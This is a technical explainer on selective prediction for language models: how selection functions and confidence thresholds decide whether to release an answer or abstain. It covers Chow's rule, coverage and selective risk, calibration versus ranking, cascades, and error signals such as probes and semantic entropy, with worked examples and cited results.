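# Learned selection functions and confidence thresholds: deciding when a language model should answer or abstain

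## What a selection function does and how it is judged

A large language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. Selective prediction, a area of machine learning, addresses this by adding a separate rule, the selection function, that either passes the model's answer to the user or replaces it with "I don't know". Most systems use a simple rule that gives each answer a single confidence score and releases the answer if the score reaches a fixed cut-off, the confidence threshold. A learned selection function has parameters that its designers fit to labelled examples, so it can weigh several signals together, including the question and the answer themselves. This may let more correct answers through at the same error rate, but it uses up labelled data and makes the error rate harder to guarantee.

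The idea is much older than language models. C. K. Chow set it out in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. The machines could reject a badly printed character instead of guessing. In a second paper, in 1970, Chow worked out the tradeoff between rejections and errors. Chow assumed in both papers that the designer knows the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that assumption in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) and asked what a system can achieve when it learns from a finite sample. For the special case where a perfect classifier exists and no error is tolerable, they found that the best selection function rejects every input on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree, rather than applying a threshold to a score.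 In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the subject to deep learning, using labelled data to choose a confidence threshold for a trained image classifier without changing the classifier itself.

### Coverage and selective risk

Write x for a question and G(x) for the answer that a fixed language model G gives to it. The selection function s takes both and returns 1 or 0:

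s(x, G(x)) ∈ {0, 1}

If s is 1, the user sees G(x), which is then a released answer. If s is 0, the user sees "I don't know". *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation and leaves the form of s open. In the simplest case, s is 1 when a confidence score is at least τ and 0 otherwise. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of thresholding as the usual practice. The score might be the probability the model gave its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time). Another way to get a score is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token.

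Coverage is the share of all questions for which the selection function releases an answer. Selective risk, which Lee and colleagues call the false discovery rate, is the share of released answers that are wrong. Here are ten questions with invented answers and scores.

| Question | Model's answer | Score | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris | 0.97 | right |
| Chemical symbol for gold | Au | 0.94 | right |
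| Author of *Emma* | Jane Austen | 0.91 | right |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | 0.88 | wrong |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell | 1989 | 0.82 | right |
| Longest river in France | Loire | 0.74 | right |
| Element with atomic number 74 | Tantalum | 0.63 | wrong |
| Composer of *The Planets* | Gustav Holst | 0.55 | right |
| Year of the Treaty of Utrecht | 1715 | 0.41 | wrong |
| Capital of Burkina Faso | Bamako | 0.30 | wrong |

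Different thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Released | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.85 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

A higher threshold usually lowers selective risk, but not always. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.85 increases the risk because the system withholds two more right answers but still releases the wrong answer, Sydney. At 0.70 the system makes one error in ten questions, but its selective risk is one in six because it releases only six answers. Chow's error rate is a fraction of all inputs, so figures from the older literature look lower than selective risks.

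Coverage and selective risk are not much use without each other. A system can reach full coverage by answering everything or avoid all errors by always abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) tested two selection functions on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, using 2,000 trivia questions. With the cut-off at 0.85, a threshold on the model's own score had a selective risk of zero but released only two answers. A learned selection function, a version of the same model fine-tuned to judge question–answer pairs, released 20.9% of the answers, and 11.3% of those were wrong. Most users would surely prefer the learned function, though selective risk alone would rank it lower.

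Selective risk also depends on who or what decides that an answer is wrong. Terven and colleagues used exact matching against a list of accepted answers, which is easy to run but strict. An annotator, with help from ChatGPT, reviewed 150 of the responses and found that 40 the matching had marked wrong were right. The sample was not random, so this is not an estimate of how often exact matching fails. Lee and colleagues try to avoid the problem by counting an answer as right if the reference answer follows from it.

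### Chow's rule

How likely should an answer be to be right before a system releases it? That depends on what an error costs compared with an abstention. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs c, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a right answer costs nothing. Let p be the correctness probability, meaning the true probability that the answer is correct given everything the selection function has as input. Releasing the answer then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and abstaining costs c. Releasing is cheaper when 1 − p < c, which is to say when

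p > 1 − c.

Applying the rule to each question separately also minimises the total loss, because the total is a sum over questions and the decision on one question does not change the loss on another.

This is Chow's rule. Real costs are rarely on a scale from 0 to 1, but only their proportions matter, so c is the extra cost of an abstention over a right answer divided by the extra cost of an error over a right answer. If a wrong reply to a customer costs £20 to put right and passing the question to a colleague costs £3, then c is 3/20, or 0.15, and the system should release answers that have a probability above 0.85 of being correct.

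Under this rule, every released answer has an error probability of at most c, so selective risk cannot exceed c. Answers just inside the threshold are correct with a probability of about 1 − c, so tightening the rule slightly at c = 0.15 discards about 85 right answers for every 15 wrong ones. At c = 0.05, it discards about 95 for every 5. Chow (1970) made the same observation about character readers, where removing the last few errors takes a great many rejections. He also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without anyone checking the outputs.

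All of this requires the true p, which nobody knows for a language model's answers. A practical selection function uses an estimate of p, and measuring how good that estimate is requires labelled examples.

It can also be hard to choose a penalty for abstaining, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An operator may prefer to set a target, such as the highest coverage with a selective risk of at most 5%, or the lowest selective risk with a coverage of at least 80%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that for any fixed classifier, these problems have the same form of solution as the version with a penalty for abstaining. The best selection function releases an answer when the answer's error probability is below a cut-off, abstains when it is above, and uses a weighted coin toss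 when it equals the cut-off.

The cut-off on the probability of error is c when the cost is known, but it depends on the mix of questions when the goal is a target error rate. Suppose half the answers have p = 0.99 and half have p = 0.93. Releasing all of them gives a selective risk of 4%, which meets a 5% target, although Chow's rule with c = 0.05 would reject every answer in the weaker half. A 5% target therefore does not require each released answer to be at least 95% likely to be right.

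### The same rule as a score

Benchmarks award points instead of assigning losses. An equivalent scoring rule gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The expected score for answering is p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p > t, which is Chow's rule with t = 1 − c.

Terven and colleagues use this scoring rule, and t = 0.85 is one of their two main settings. At that setting, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so one mistake cancels between five and six right answers. An answer with p = 0.9 has an expected score of +0.05, and one with p = 0.8 has −0.05. In the ten-question example, releasing every answer that scores above 0.85 gives three right answers and one wrong one, Sydney. The total is 3 × 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.40, which is worse than never answering. A cut-off of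 0.90 excludes Sydney and raises the total to +0.45.

Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention, so a guess is worth making if it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guessing for this reason. Their earlier *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that benchmarks state t in the prompt and give 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. These are the scores from the rule above divided by 1 − t. At t = 0.85, the penalty is about 5.7 points.

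The average score per question ties the two measures together:

average score = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

The average score is positive only if the accuracy of the released answers exceeds t. In the trivia test at t = 0.85, the threshold's two correct answers gave it an average score of 0.00015, while the learned selection function scored 0.0078. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the threshold did better than the learned selection function, but both scored lower than always abstaining would have. The threshold released one answer out of 500, which was wrong, for a selective risk of 100% and an average score of −0.0017. The learned selection function released 4.3% of its answers, of which 33.8% were wrong, and scored −0.0082 because, at that penalty, its several wrong answers lowered the average more than the threshold's single one did.

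### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if, among the answers that score p, a fraction p are correct. It ranks well if right answers score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes as the proportion of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. Ties count half, so a score that is useless for ranking gets 0.5.

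If a model is right 60% of the time and every answer gets a score of 0.6, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but their AUC is 0.5 and any threshold releases either every answer or none.

Suppose the model answers ten questions. Its six right answers all score 0.98 and its four wrong ones all score 0.95. The ranking is perfect, but the calibration is terrible, since answers that score 0.95 are never correct. Someone who reads the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.85 releases all ten answers, for a selective risk of 40%. Checking a few labelled examples first would lead them to set it at 0.97, which releases only the six right answers.

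This is why Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that a confidence score rank answers coherently. If the threshold comes from labelled data, the scale of the score does not matter. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that selective accuracy does not change under any strictly increasing transformation of the score. Calibration matters when the threshold comes from a stated cost or a requested t and is not adjusted afterwards.

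Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its answers was true, used the resulting probability as a score, and released the answers that scored above the requested threshold t. Averaged over t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, they released 71.0% of the trivia answers using the raw score, and 35.7% of those were wrong. After recalibrating the score on 500 labelled answers, they released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. Recalibration turned a loss on the scoring rule into a small gain, but it did not improve the ranking of the answers, and the AUC stayed at 0.779. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) concludes more generally that better calibration does not guarantee better ranking, and that improving the ranking takes a score that learns to separate easy cases from hard ones.

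### Training the model to abstain

A selection function works on the output of a fixed model. The alternative is to train the model itself to say "I don't know". *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) does this with rewards and penalties. The user states a confidence target in the prompt, and the model learns to answer or abstain accordingly, without an external rule to turn a score into a decision. The paper cites an earlier attempt that failed to make the model behave differently at different targets.

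Terven and colleagues also tried it, with the scoring rule above as the reward, and they identify one way it can fail. Their method samples several responses to a question and compares the reward of each with the average of the others. If every response is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards by the same amount, so the comparison cancels the change out. t affects the comparison only when some responses abstain and others do not. In their runs, raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about two percentage points, whether or not the reward depended on the target. The runs were short and used 504 questions, so they are weak evidence against the approach in general.

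A selection function needs no access to the model's weights, and Lee and colleagues used theirs with the closed model GPT-3.5-Turbo. It adds a scoring step to every question and cannot correct a wrong answer, whereas training the model may change its answers as well as its decision to give them. Because a selection function leaves the answers unchanged, the same correctness labels can be used to test every selection function on that model. A retrained model gives different answers, which need new labels.

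## When a confidence threshold is enough and when it is not

For a fixed model, the best selection function applies a threshold to p, the probability that the model's answer is correct, which nobody can observe. Chow's rule has this form, and so do the best rules for a target error rate or a target coverage. A learned selection function can therefore beat a confidence threshold only if the confidence score is a poor substitute for p.

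A confidence score can replace the probability that an answer is correct if it ranks answers in the same order. Franc and colleagues call such a score proper. With the right threshold, a proper score does as well as any rule could. A score is not proper if it ranks answers in the wrong order, or if it gives the same value to answers with different probabilities of being correct because it omits information that would distinguish them.

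Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the same condition from hypothesis testing. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to rank inputs is by a likelihood ratio, which here is how common an input is among those the model answers correctly divided by how common it is among those it answers incorrectly. Multiplying that ratio by the model's overall odds of being right gives p/(1 − p), so the ratio ranks inputs exactly as p does. Heng and Soh prove that a classifier's highest class probability is an optimal score if it equals p for every input. Ordinary calibration is a much weaker condition, since it only requires each score to equal the average of p over all the inputs that share that score.

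### Four groups of questions

Suppose a model answers questions about people and about quantities, and its confidence score is either high or low. The four combinations of question type and confidence are equally common, and the model's accuracy differs between them.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about people | 95% correct | 90% correct |
| Questions about quantities | 70% correct | 40% correct |

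The operator wants a selective risk of at most 10%. Releasing only the high-confidence answers gives an error rate of 17.5%, halfway between 5% and 30%. Releasing everything gives 26.25%. No confidence threshold meets the target, and releasing a random half of the high-confidence answers doesn't help, because the error rate stays the same.

A selection function that also takes the topic as input can release all the answers about people and none about quantities, which gives a selective risk of 7.5% at 50% coverage. A threshold on confidence alone cannot make this selection, because the confidence score ranks the high-confidence answers about quantities, which are right 70% of the time, above the low-confidence answers about people, which are right 90% of the time.

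The 7.5% is below the 10% target, so some of the confident answers about quantities can also be released. Out of 100 questions, the 50 released answers contain 3.75 errors on average, which is 1.25 fewer than the target allows. Each confident answer about a quantity adds 0.30 expected errors and raises the number allowed by 0.10, so it reduces this margin by 0.20. The margin is therefore enough for 1.25/0.20 = 6.25 of these answers, a quarter of the 25 available. Releasing a random quarter brings the selective risk to exactly 10% and the coverage to 56.25%.

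This is the weighted coin toss in the optimal rule that Franc and colleagues derived. It applies to the confident quantity answers because their 30% error probability is exactly at the cut-off. The toss matters only when many answers share one error probability, since hardly any answer is exactly at the cut-off if the probabilities vary smoothly. It is also a last resort, because any signal that separated the better quantity answers from the worse ones would help more.

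How much the topic is worth depends on the target. The coverages below are the highest possible, with randomising allowed in both columns.

| Target selective risk | Confidence alone | Confidence and topic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 0% | 56% |
| 20% | 58% | 84% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% |

At 30%, the operator can release everything and needs no selection function. The table also assumes that the operator knows each group's accuracy. With real data, the operator has to estimate four accuracies instead of two from the same number of correctness labels, so the estimates are noisier.

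Even after the confidence score is recalibrated, an operator can only release the high-confidence answers, all the answers or none. Of the high-confidence answers, 82.5% are correct, compared with 65% of the low-confidence ones, so a perfectly calibrated score takes the values 0.825 and 0.65. An operator who sees those values will at least know that no threshold can meet a 10% error target.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

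In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot compare a selection function with an oracle that releases every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a and the coverage is φ, the accuracy of the oracle's released answers is

1 if φ ≤ a, and a/φ if φ > a.

The gap is this figure minus the accuracy that the real selection function achieves at the same coverage. It splits into two parts:

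gap = (oracle accuracy − best achievable accuracy) + (best achievable accuracy − actual accuracy)

"Best achievable" means the accuracy from releasing the answers most likely to be correct. The second bracket is the ranking error, the accuracy lost because selecting by the score releases other answers instead.

In the four-group example the model is right 73.75% of the time, so the oracle has perfect accuracy at 50% coverage. The confidence threshold is 82.5% accurate at that coverage, 17.5 points lower. Releasing the answers about people instead would give 92.5%, so 10 points of the gap are ranking error that a better selection function could recover. No rule that uses only topic and confidence could recover the other 7.5 points. The ranking error is 12.5 points at 25% coverage, 8.3 points at 75%, and zero at full coverage, where every answer is released.

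Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms: ranking error, label noise that no predictor could overcome, the model's shortfall from the best possible predictor, sampling error from a finite test set, and a residual for imperfect training and changes in the data. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test examples. A selection function doesn't change the model's answers, so it can't reduce the label noise or the model's shortfall. If those two terms dominate, improving the model will help more than improving the selection function.

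Their bound needs correcting before it can be used as an exact budget. For labels 0 and 1, they measure the model's shortfall as the difference between its probability of being right and the probability that the label is 1. That difference is zero for any model that always predicts 1, however inaccurate it is. If the label is 1 in 40% of cases whatever the input, such a model has a gap of 60 points at 40% coverage, but the bound's terms add up to only 40. Measuring the shortfall against the accuracy of the best predictor adds the missing 20 points. The definition of ranking error is sound.

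### Why recalibration rarely changes the order

The result for the four groups holds for any score and any strictly increasing function f, because a score is at least τ exactly when f(score) is at least f(τ). The ranking error therefore stays the same at every coverage. If f is flat in places, as in methods that sort scores into bins, it creates ties between answers that the raw score had separated, which can increase the ranking error.

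Recalibrating separately for each topic would work in the example, because it would give the four groups the values 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. But that recalibration takes both the topic and the score as inputs, so it is already a learned selection function.

Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, is a partial exception. A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T before that step. With two possible answers the order of the confidence scores cannot change, so the method cannot reorder a score that only compares "True" with "False". With three or more it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

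| Logits | Highest probability at T = 1 | Highest probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The input in the top row looks safer at T = 1, but the other one looks safer at T = 3. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't quite follow, because the order in their example stays reversed at every temperature above the crossing point. A pair of inputs therefore doesn't need finely tuned logits to swap. They also cite earlier work in which temperature scaling did improve selective prediction.

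Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. They trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared several confidence scores. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the average gap is the distance to the oracle averaged over all coverages. Rabanser and Papernot report these figures, averaged over five training runs:

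| Classifier | Source of the score | Calibration error | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Highest class probability | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Small network | The same, after temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Small network | Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| Small network | Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Highest class probability | 0.052 | 0.033 |
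| ResNet-18 | Ensemble of five networks | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Highest class probability | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| WideResNet-50 | Ensemble of five networks | 0.030 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but almost none of the gap. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples while the network trains, reduced the gap slightly more, although its calibration was much worse. The ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, cut the gap by about a quarter.

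The ensemble's advantage does not come only from better ranking, because averaging five networks changes the predictions as well as the scores. Self-adaptive training also changes both, so neither method cleanly tests what a selection function could do for a fixed model. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 shrank the gap far more than any change of score did.

Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small check on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models, using multiple-choice questions and the probability of the first answer token. Temperature scaling improved the 4-billion-parameter model's calibration but did not reduce the gap. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies did reduce it. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 4-billion-parameter model's average gap was 0.107 overall, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest, so most of the gap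 on MMLU seems to come from the questions themselves. The check did not cover free-form answers, which are harder to score.

### Predicting the model's errors

Nobody can compute the ranking error directly, because it depends on p, which is unknown. An indirect test is to train another model to predict which answers are wrong. If that model predicts errors better than the original model's confidence score does, the score must be missing useful information.

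The theory behind this test uses multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many groups as well as overall. In the four-group example, a score of 0.825 is calibrated overall but too low for questions about people and too high for questions about quantities. An error predictor that takes the topic as input would have a mean squared error of 0.147 in predicting whether an answer is wrong, compared with 0.186 for the calibrated score alone. Rabanser and Papernot adapt a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues under which such an advantage exists exactly when the model violates multicalibration.

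They then derive a bound on the ranking error, √(2A), where A is the largest advantage that any error predictor in a given family achieves. The proof omits a division by coverage, and the bound fails at low coverage. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are right, the rest are wrong, and the score is unrelated to correctness. A perfect error predictor then has an advantage of 0.09, so the bound puts the ranking error at 0.42 or less. But at 10% coverage, the best rule has 100% accuracy and the score has 10%, so the ranking error is 0.90. A small advantage in squared error therefore does not prove that a threshold is good enough for an operator who releases few answers.

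Rabanser and Papernot trained ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. They tracked how much the small network's advantage over the classifier's confidence grew during training. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, the advantage barely grew, so the confidence already contained most of the useful information in the features. On CIFAR-100, it grew a lot for the plain and temperature-scaled scores but hardly at all for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 types of car, only the ensemble showed little growth.

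These results suggest that the value of a learned selection function varies a great deal between tasks, even for one type of classifier. But squared error also penalises bad calibration, so an error predictor can achieve a lower squared error than the confidence score by correcting the score's scale, without ranking the answers any better. In the ten-answer example from the section on calibration and ranking, every right answer scored 0.98 and every wrong one 0.95. An error predictor could have a much lower squared error than that score, even though the score already ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The temperature-scaled results are more convincing because the scale was already roughly right.

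### When the score measures something else

A confidence score can also fail when no outside information, such as a topic label, is missing. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), study classifiers that choose between a positive and a negative label by the sign of a function h(x). The usual confidence score is the distance of h(x) from zero. If h(x) is the true probability of a positive label minus ½, the optimal rule is to abstain when this distance is below ½ − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining. But real classifiers come from a limited family, such as straight lines, and the best classifier in that family may have a score that is only weakly related to whether its label is correct.

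They show this with a one-dimensional example. In a version with invented numbers, x is spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Range of x | True label |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | positive or negative with equal probability |
| 4 to 6 | always negative |
| 6 to 10 | always positive |

The best linear classifier is h(x) = x − 6, which predicts negative below 6 and positive above. It misclassifies half of the inputs below 4, which gives an overall error rate of 20%. The best selection function withholds predictions for all inputs below 4, which leaves 60% coverage and no errors.

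A threshold on the size of h(x) does almost the opposite. It assigns the highest confidence to the inputs furthest from 6, which are those near 0, where the two labels are equally likely. As the threshold rises from 0 to 4, the selective risk rises from 20% to 50%, so the operator would do better to release everything.

The input x contains all the information the best rule needs. In this case the signed value of h(x) does too, because answering only when h(x) is above −2 gives the perfect rule. Using the size of h(x) as the confidence fails because it gives x = 3 and x = 9 the same score, although one prediction is a guess and the other is certain. The size of h(x) measures distance from the classifier's boundary, which is not the probability of being right. A language model's probability for its answer raises a similar worry, since training fits that probability to text and not directly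 to correctness.

Cortes and colleagues respond by choosing the classifier and the selection function together, each from its own family of functions. In their experiments, this did notably better than the best existing method based on confidence. Their bound on the expected loss contains a term that grows with the complexity of the family of selection functions, measured by how well its members can fit random labels. A richer family therefore requires more labelled examples to keep that term small.

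Their framework also allows the penalty for abstaining to depend on the input, in which case a single cut-off on p can fail even when p is known exactly. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and abstaining has a penalty of 0.05 on an urgent question and 0.30 on an idle one. The system should then answer urgent questions only when p is above 0.95, and idle ones when p is above 0.70. A single cut-off low enough to release an idle answer with p = 0.71 would also release an urgent answer with p = 0.80, which the system should withhold.

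### Passing the question to another model

Many systems use a cascade, in which a small model passes difficult questions to a larger, more expensive model instead of replying "I don't know". *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines when the small model's confidence is enough to decide which questions to pass on.

Let p be the probability that the small model is right about a question, q the probability that the large one is, and c the cost of calling the large model. Passing the question on is worthwhile when

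q − p > c.

If the large model is always right, then q = 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. Otherwise the decision depends on both models. Suppose c is 0.10. On one question, p is 0.50 and q is 0.55, so the small model should answer because the gain from using the large model, 0.05, is less than c. On another, p is 0.70 and q is 0.95, so the gain is 0.25 and the large model should answer. Any threshold on the small model's confidence that sends the second question to the large model would also send the first, even if the confidence equalled p exactly.

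Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on p is as good as the optimal rule if sorting questions by p gives the same order as sorting them by p − q. This is true when q is the same for every question. It can also be true when both models are less accurate on the same questions, provided that the large model's advantage, q − p, shrinks as p rises. For example, if q = 0.5 + 0.5p, the advantage is 0.5 − 0.5p. Conditions like these are probably common, which would help explain why confidence thresholds work so well in practice.

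The authors also tested three situations in which the condition breaks down, all with image classifiers:

- The large model is a specialist. They trained it on every dog picture in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on only a small share of the other pictures. A confidence threshold passed it pictures of other things, on which it did worse than the small model. When the large model had seen all the pictures, learned rules gained little.
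- Some labels are random. They scrambled the training labels of 10 or 25 of the classes in CIFAR-100. The small model was unsure about those images, but the large model could do no better, so passing them on wasted money.
- The mix of classes changes. They trained both models with 500 images for each common class and 50 for each rare one, then tested on equal numbers. The large model coped better with the rare classes, and a learned rule could pick those images out.

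The learned rules used a small network to predict how much the large model would help, based on the small model's full list of class probabilities. The system could therefore decide whether to call the large model without running it first. In all three situations, these rules gave higher accuracy than the confidence threshold across much of the range of rates at which the system called the large model.

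A learned rule turns back into a confidence threshold if nothing in the available inputs predicts where the large model will fail, because the best estimate of q is then a constant. It also adds little if the large model's confidence is just the true probability of each label, because an accurate small model already estimates that probability. Learned rules can also overfit. When the specialist's training data included 8% of the non-dog pictures, its strengths became harder to predict, and one learned rule, based on a network with only two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, did well on its training examples but failed on new ones.

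The same reasoning applies when a system passes the questions it abstains on to a person. If the person is about equally reliable on everything, the model's probability of being correct is enough to decide which questions to pass on. If the person is a tax lawyer, the topic matters too, because the lawyer will also be unable to answer some of the questions on which the model is least reliable.

### Checking for spare information

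Before training a selection function, someone with a set of labelled answers can check whether the confidence score leaves out information that helps predict which answers are correct. The simplest check is to group answers with nearly equal scores and compare accuracy within each group, for instance across topics, question types, or answer lengths. If the score already includes all the relevant information, accuracy within each group should be about the same across these categories.

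Large differences can be detected with little data. With 100 labelled answers in each of the four groups from the example, the difference between 95% and 70% has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Detecting a small difference takes far more data. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 900 answers in each group being compared.

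When there are many possible signals, it is easier to test them together. One way is to fit two models on half of the labelled answers, one that predicts correctness from the confidence score alone and one that also uses the extra signals, and then compare them on the other half. The score-only model should be free to recalibrate the score, since otherwise the richer model could do better just by correcting the scale. The split matters because, among twenty useless signals, one or two will often look useful on the data used to find them.

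Better prediction justifies replacing the threshold only if the extra signal moves answers across the cut-off. If the signal separates answers that are 99% likely to be right from others that are 95% likely, an operator with a 10% error target would release both groups anyway. Operators can check this by ranking the held-out answers by each model's predictions and comparing the error rates at the intended coverage. If the rates are about the same, the threshold is the better choice for now, but that result applies only to the signals tested. In the four-group example, topic labels would have revealed the problem at once, while answer length might not have.

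## Choosing the inputs and the form of the selection function

If a confidence score leaves out useful information, the designer has to choose which signals to add and how to combine them. Signals differ in how much compute they need and in which errors they miss. A second signal adds little if it misses the same errors as the first.

### Six kinds of signal

| Signal | How to compute it | Extra cost per question | Errors it tends to miss |
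|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or average their logarithms | None, if the provider exposes the probabilities | Wrong answers that are common in the training text |
| True-or-false judgement | Ask the model whether its answer is true | One short extra pass through the model | Misconceptions that affect the judgement as well as the answer |
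| Agreement | Sample several answers and measure how many match in meaning | Several more answers, plus the comparisons | Errors that recur in every sample |
| Hidden activations | Train a small network, called a probe, on the numbers inside the model as it processes the answer | Almost none, but it needs labels and access to the model's internals | Errors unlike those in the probe's training data |
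| Question features | Topic, length, or a numerical summary of the text | Very little, and no answer is necessary | Anything specific to the answer the model gave |
| Retrieved evidence | Search for documents and test whether they support the answer | A search and a pass through a model that reads the results | Errors the documents share, and questions on which the search finds nothing |

The probability of an answer depends on its wording as well as its content. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.90 and a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.60, even if both mean "Paris". Averaging the tokens' log probabilities removes most of this length effect, but the model still splits probability between different phrasings of the same answer.

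Question features such as topic and length cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. If a model answers "Canberra" in half its samples and "Sydney" in the other half, these features are the same for both answers.

Retrieved evidence is the only signal in the table that comes from outside the question and the model, so it can reveal an error even when the model is completely confident. One test is whether a retrieved passage implies the answer, much as Lee and colleagues test answers against a reference to assign correctness labels. A selection function should probably have separate inputs for a search that finds nothing relevant and a search that finds a contradiction.

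### Errors the model repeats

Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not how often they are right. A common version, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and computes −Σ q log q, where q is the share of samples in each group. Ten samples split into groups of 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.80, and ten identical samples have an entropy of zero. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" all ten times and get an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

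Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They counted an error as repeated if fifteen further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, and as varying otherwise. They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. These are their AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on TriviaQA:

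| Signal | SciQ, repeated | SciQ, varying | TriviaQA, repeated | TriviaQA, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| True-or-false judgement | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Probes on two models, same dataset | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

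Semantic entropy is the best of the untrained signals for detecting varying errors but is useless for repeated ones. Repeated errors have zero entropy almost by definition, so a right answer's entropy can equal theirs but never be lower. Since ties count half, the AUC is half the share of right answers that are unanimous. If that share is 90%, the AUC is 0.45. The few values slightly above 0.5 presumably arise because the entropy estimates did not exactly match the check that defined the errors.

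Every other signal did worse on repeated errors too, but the probes kept much of their accuracy. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. The share of errors that agreement cannot detect therefore grows as models improve.

The method in the last row of the table adds a second language model. A second probe takes this model's activations as the model processes the first model's answer, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two probes' outputs. This helps because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. But some of the gain comes from using a better model. When Tan and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the smaller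 model's probe zero weight.

Reasoning seems to make the problem worse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. If five wrong answers are A, A, A, B and C, three of the ten pairs match, so the rate is 0.3. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. But reasoning also made errors rarer, so agreement does not necessarily do worse overall.

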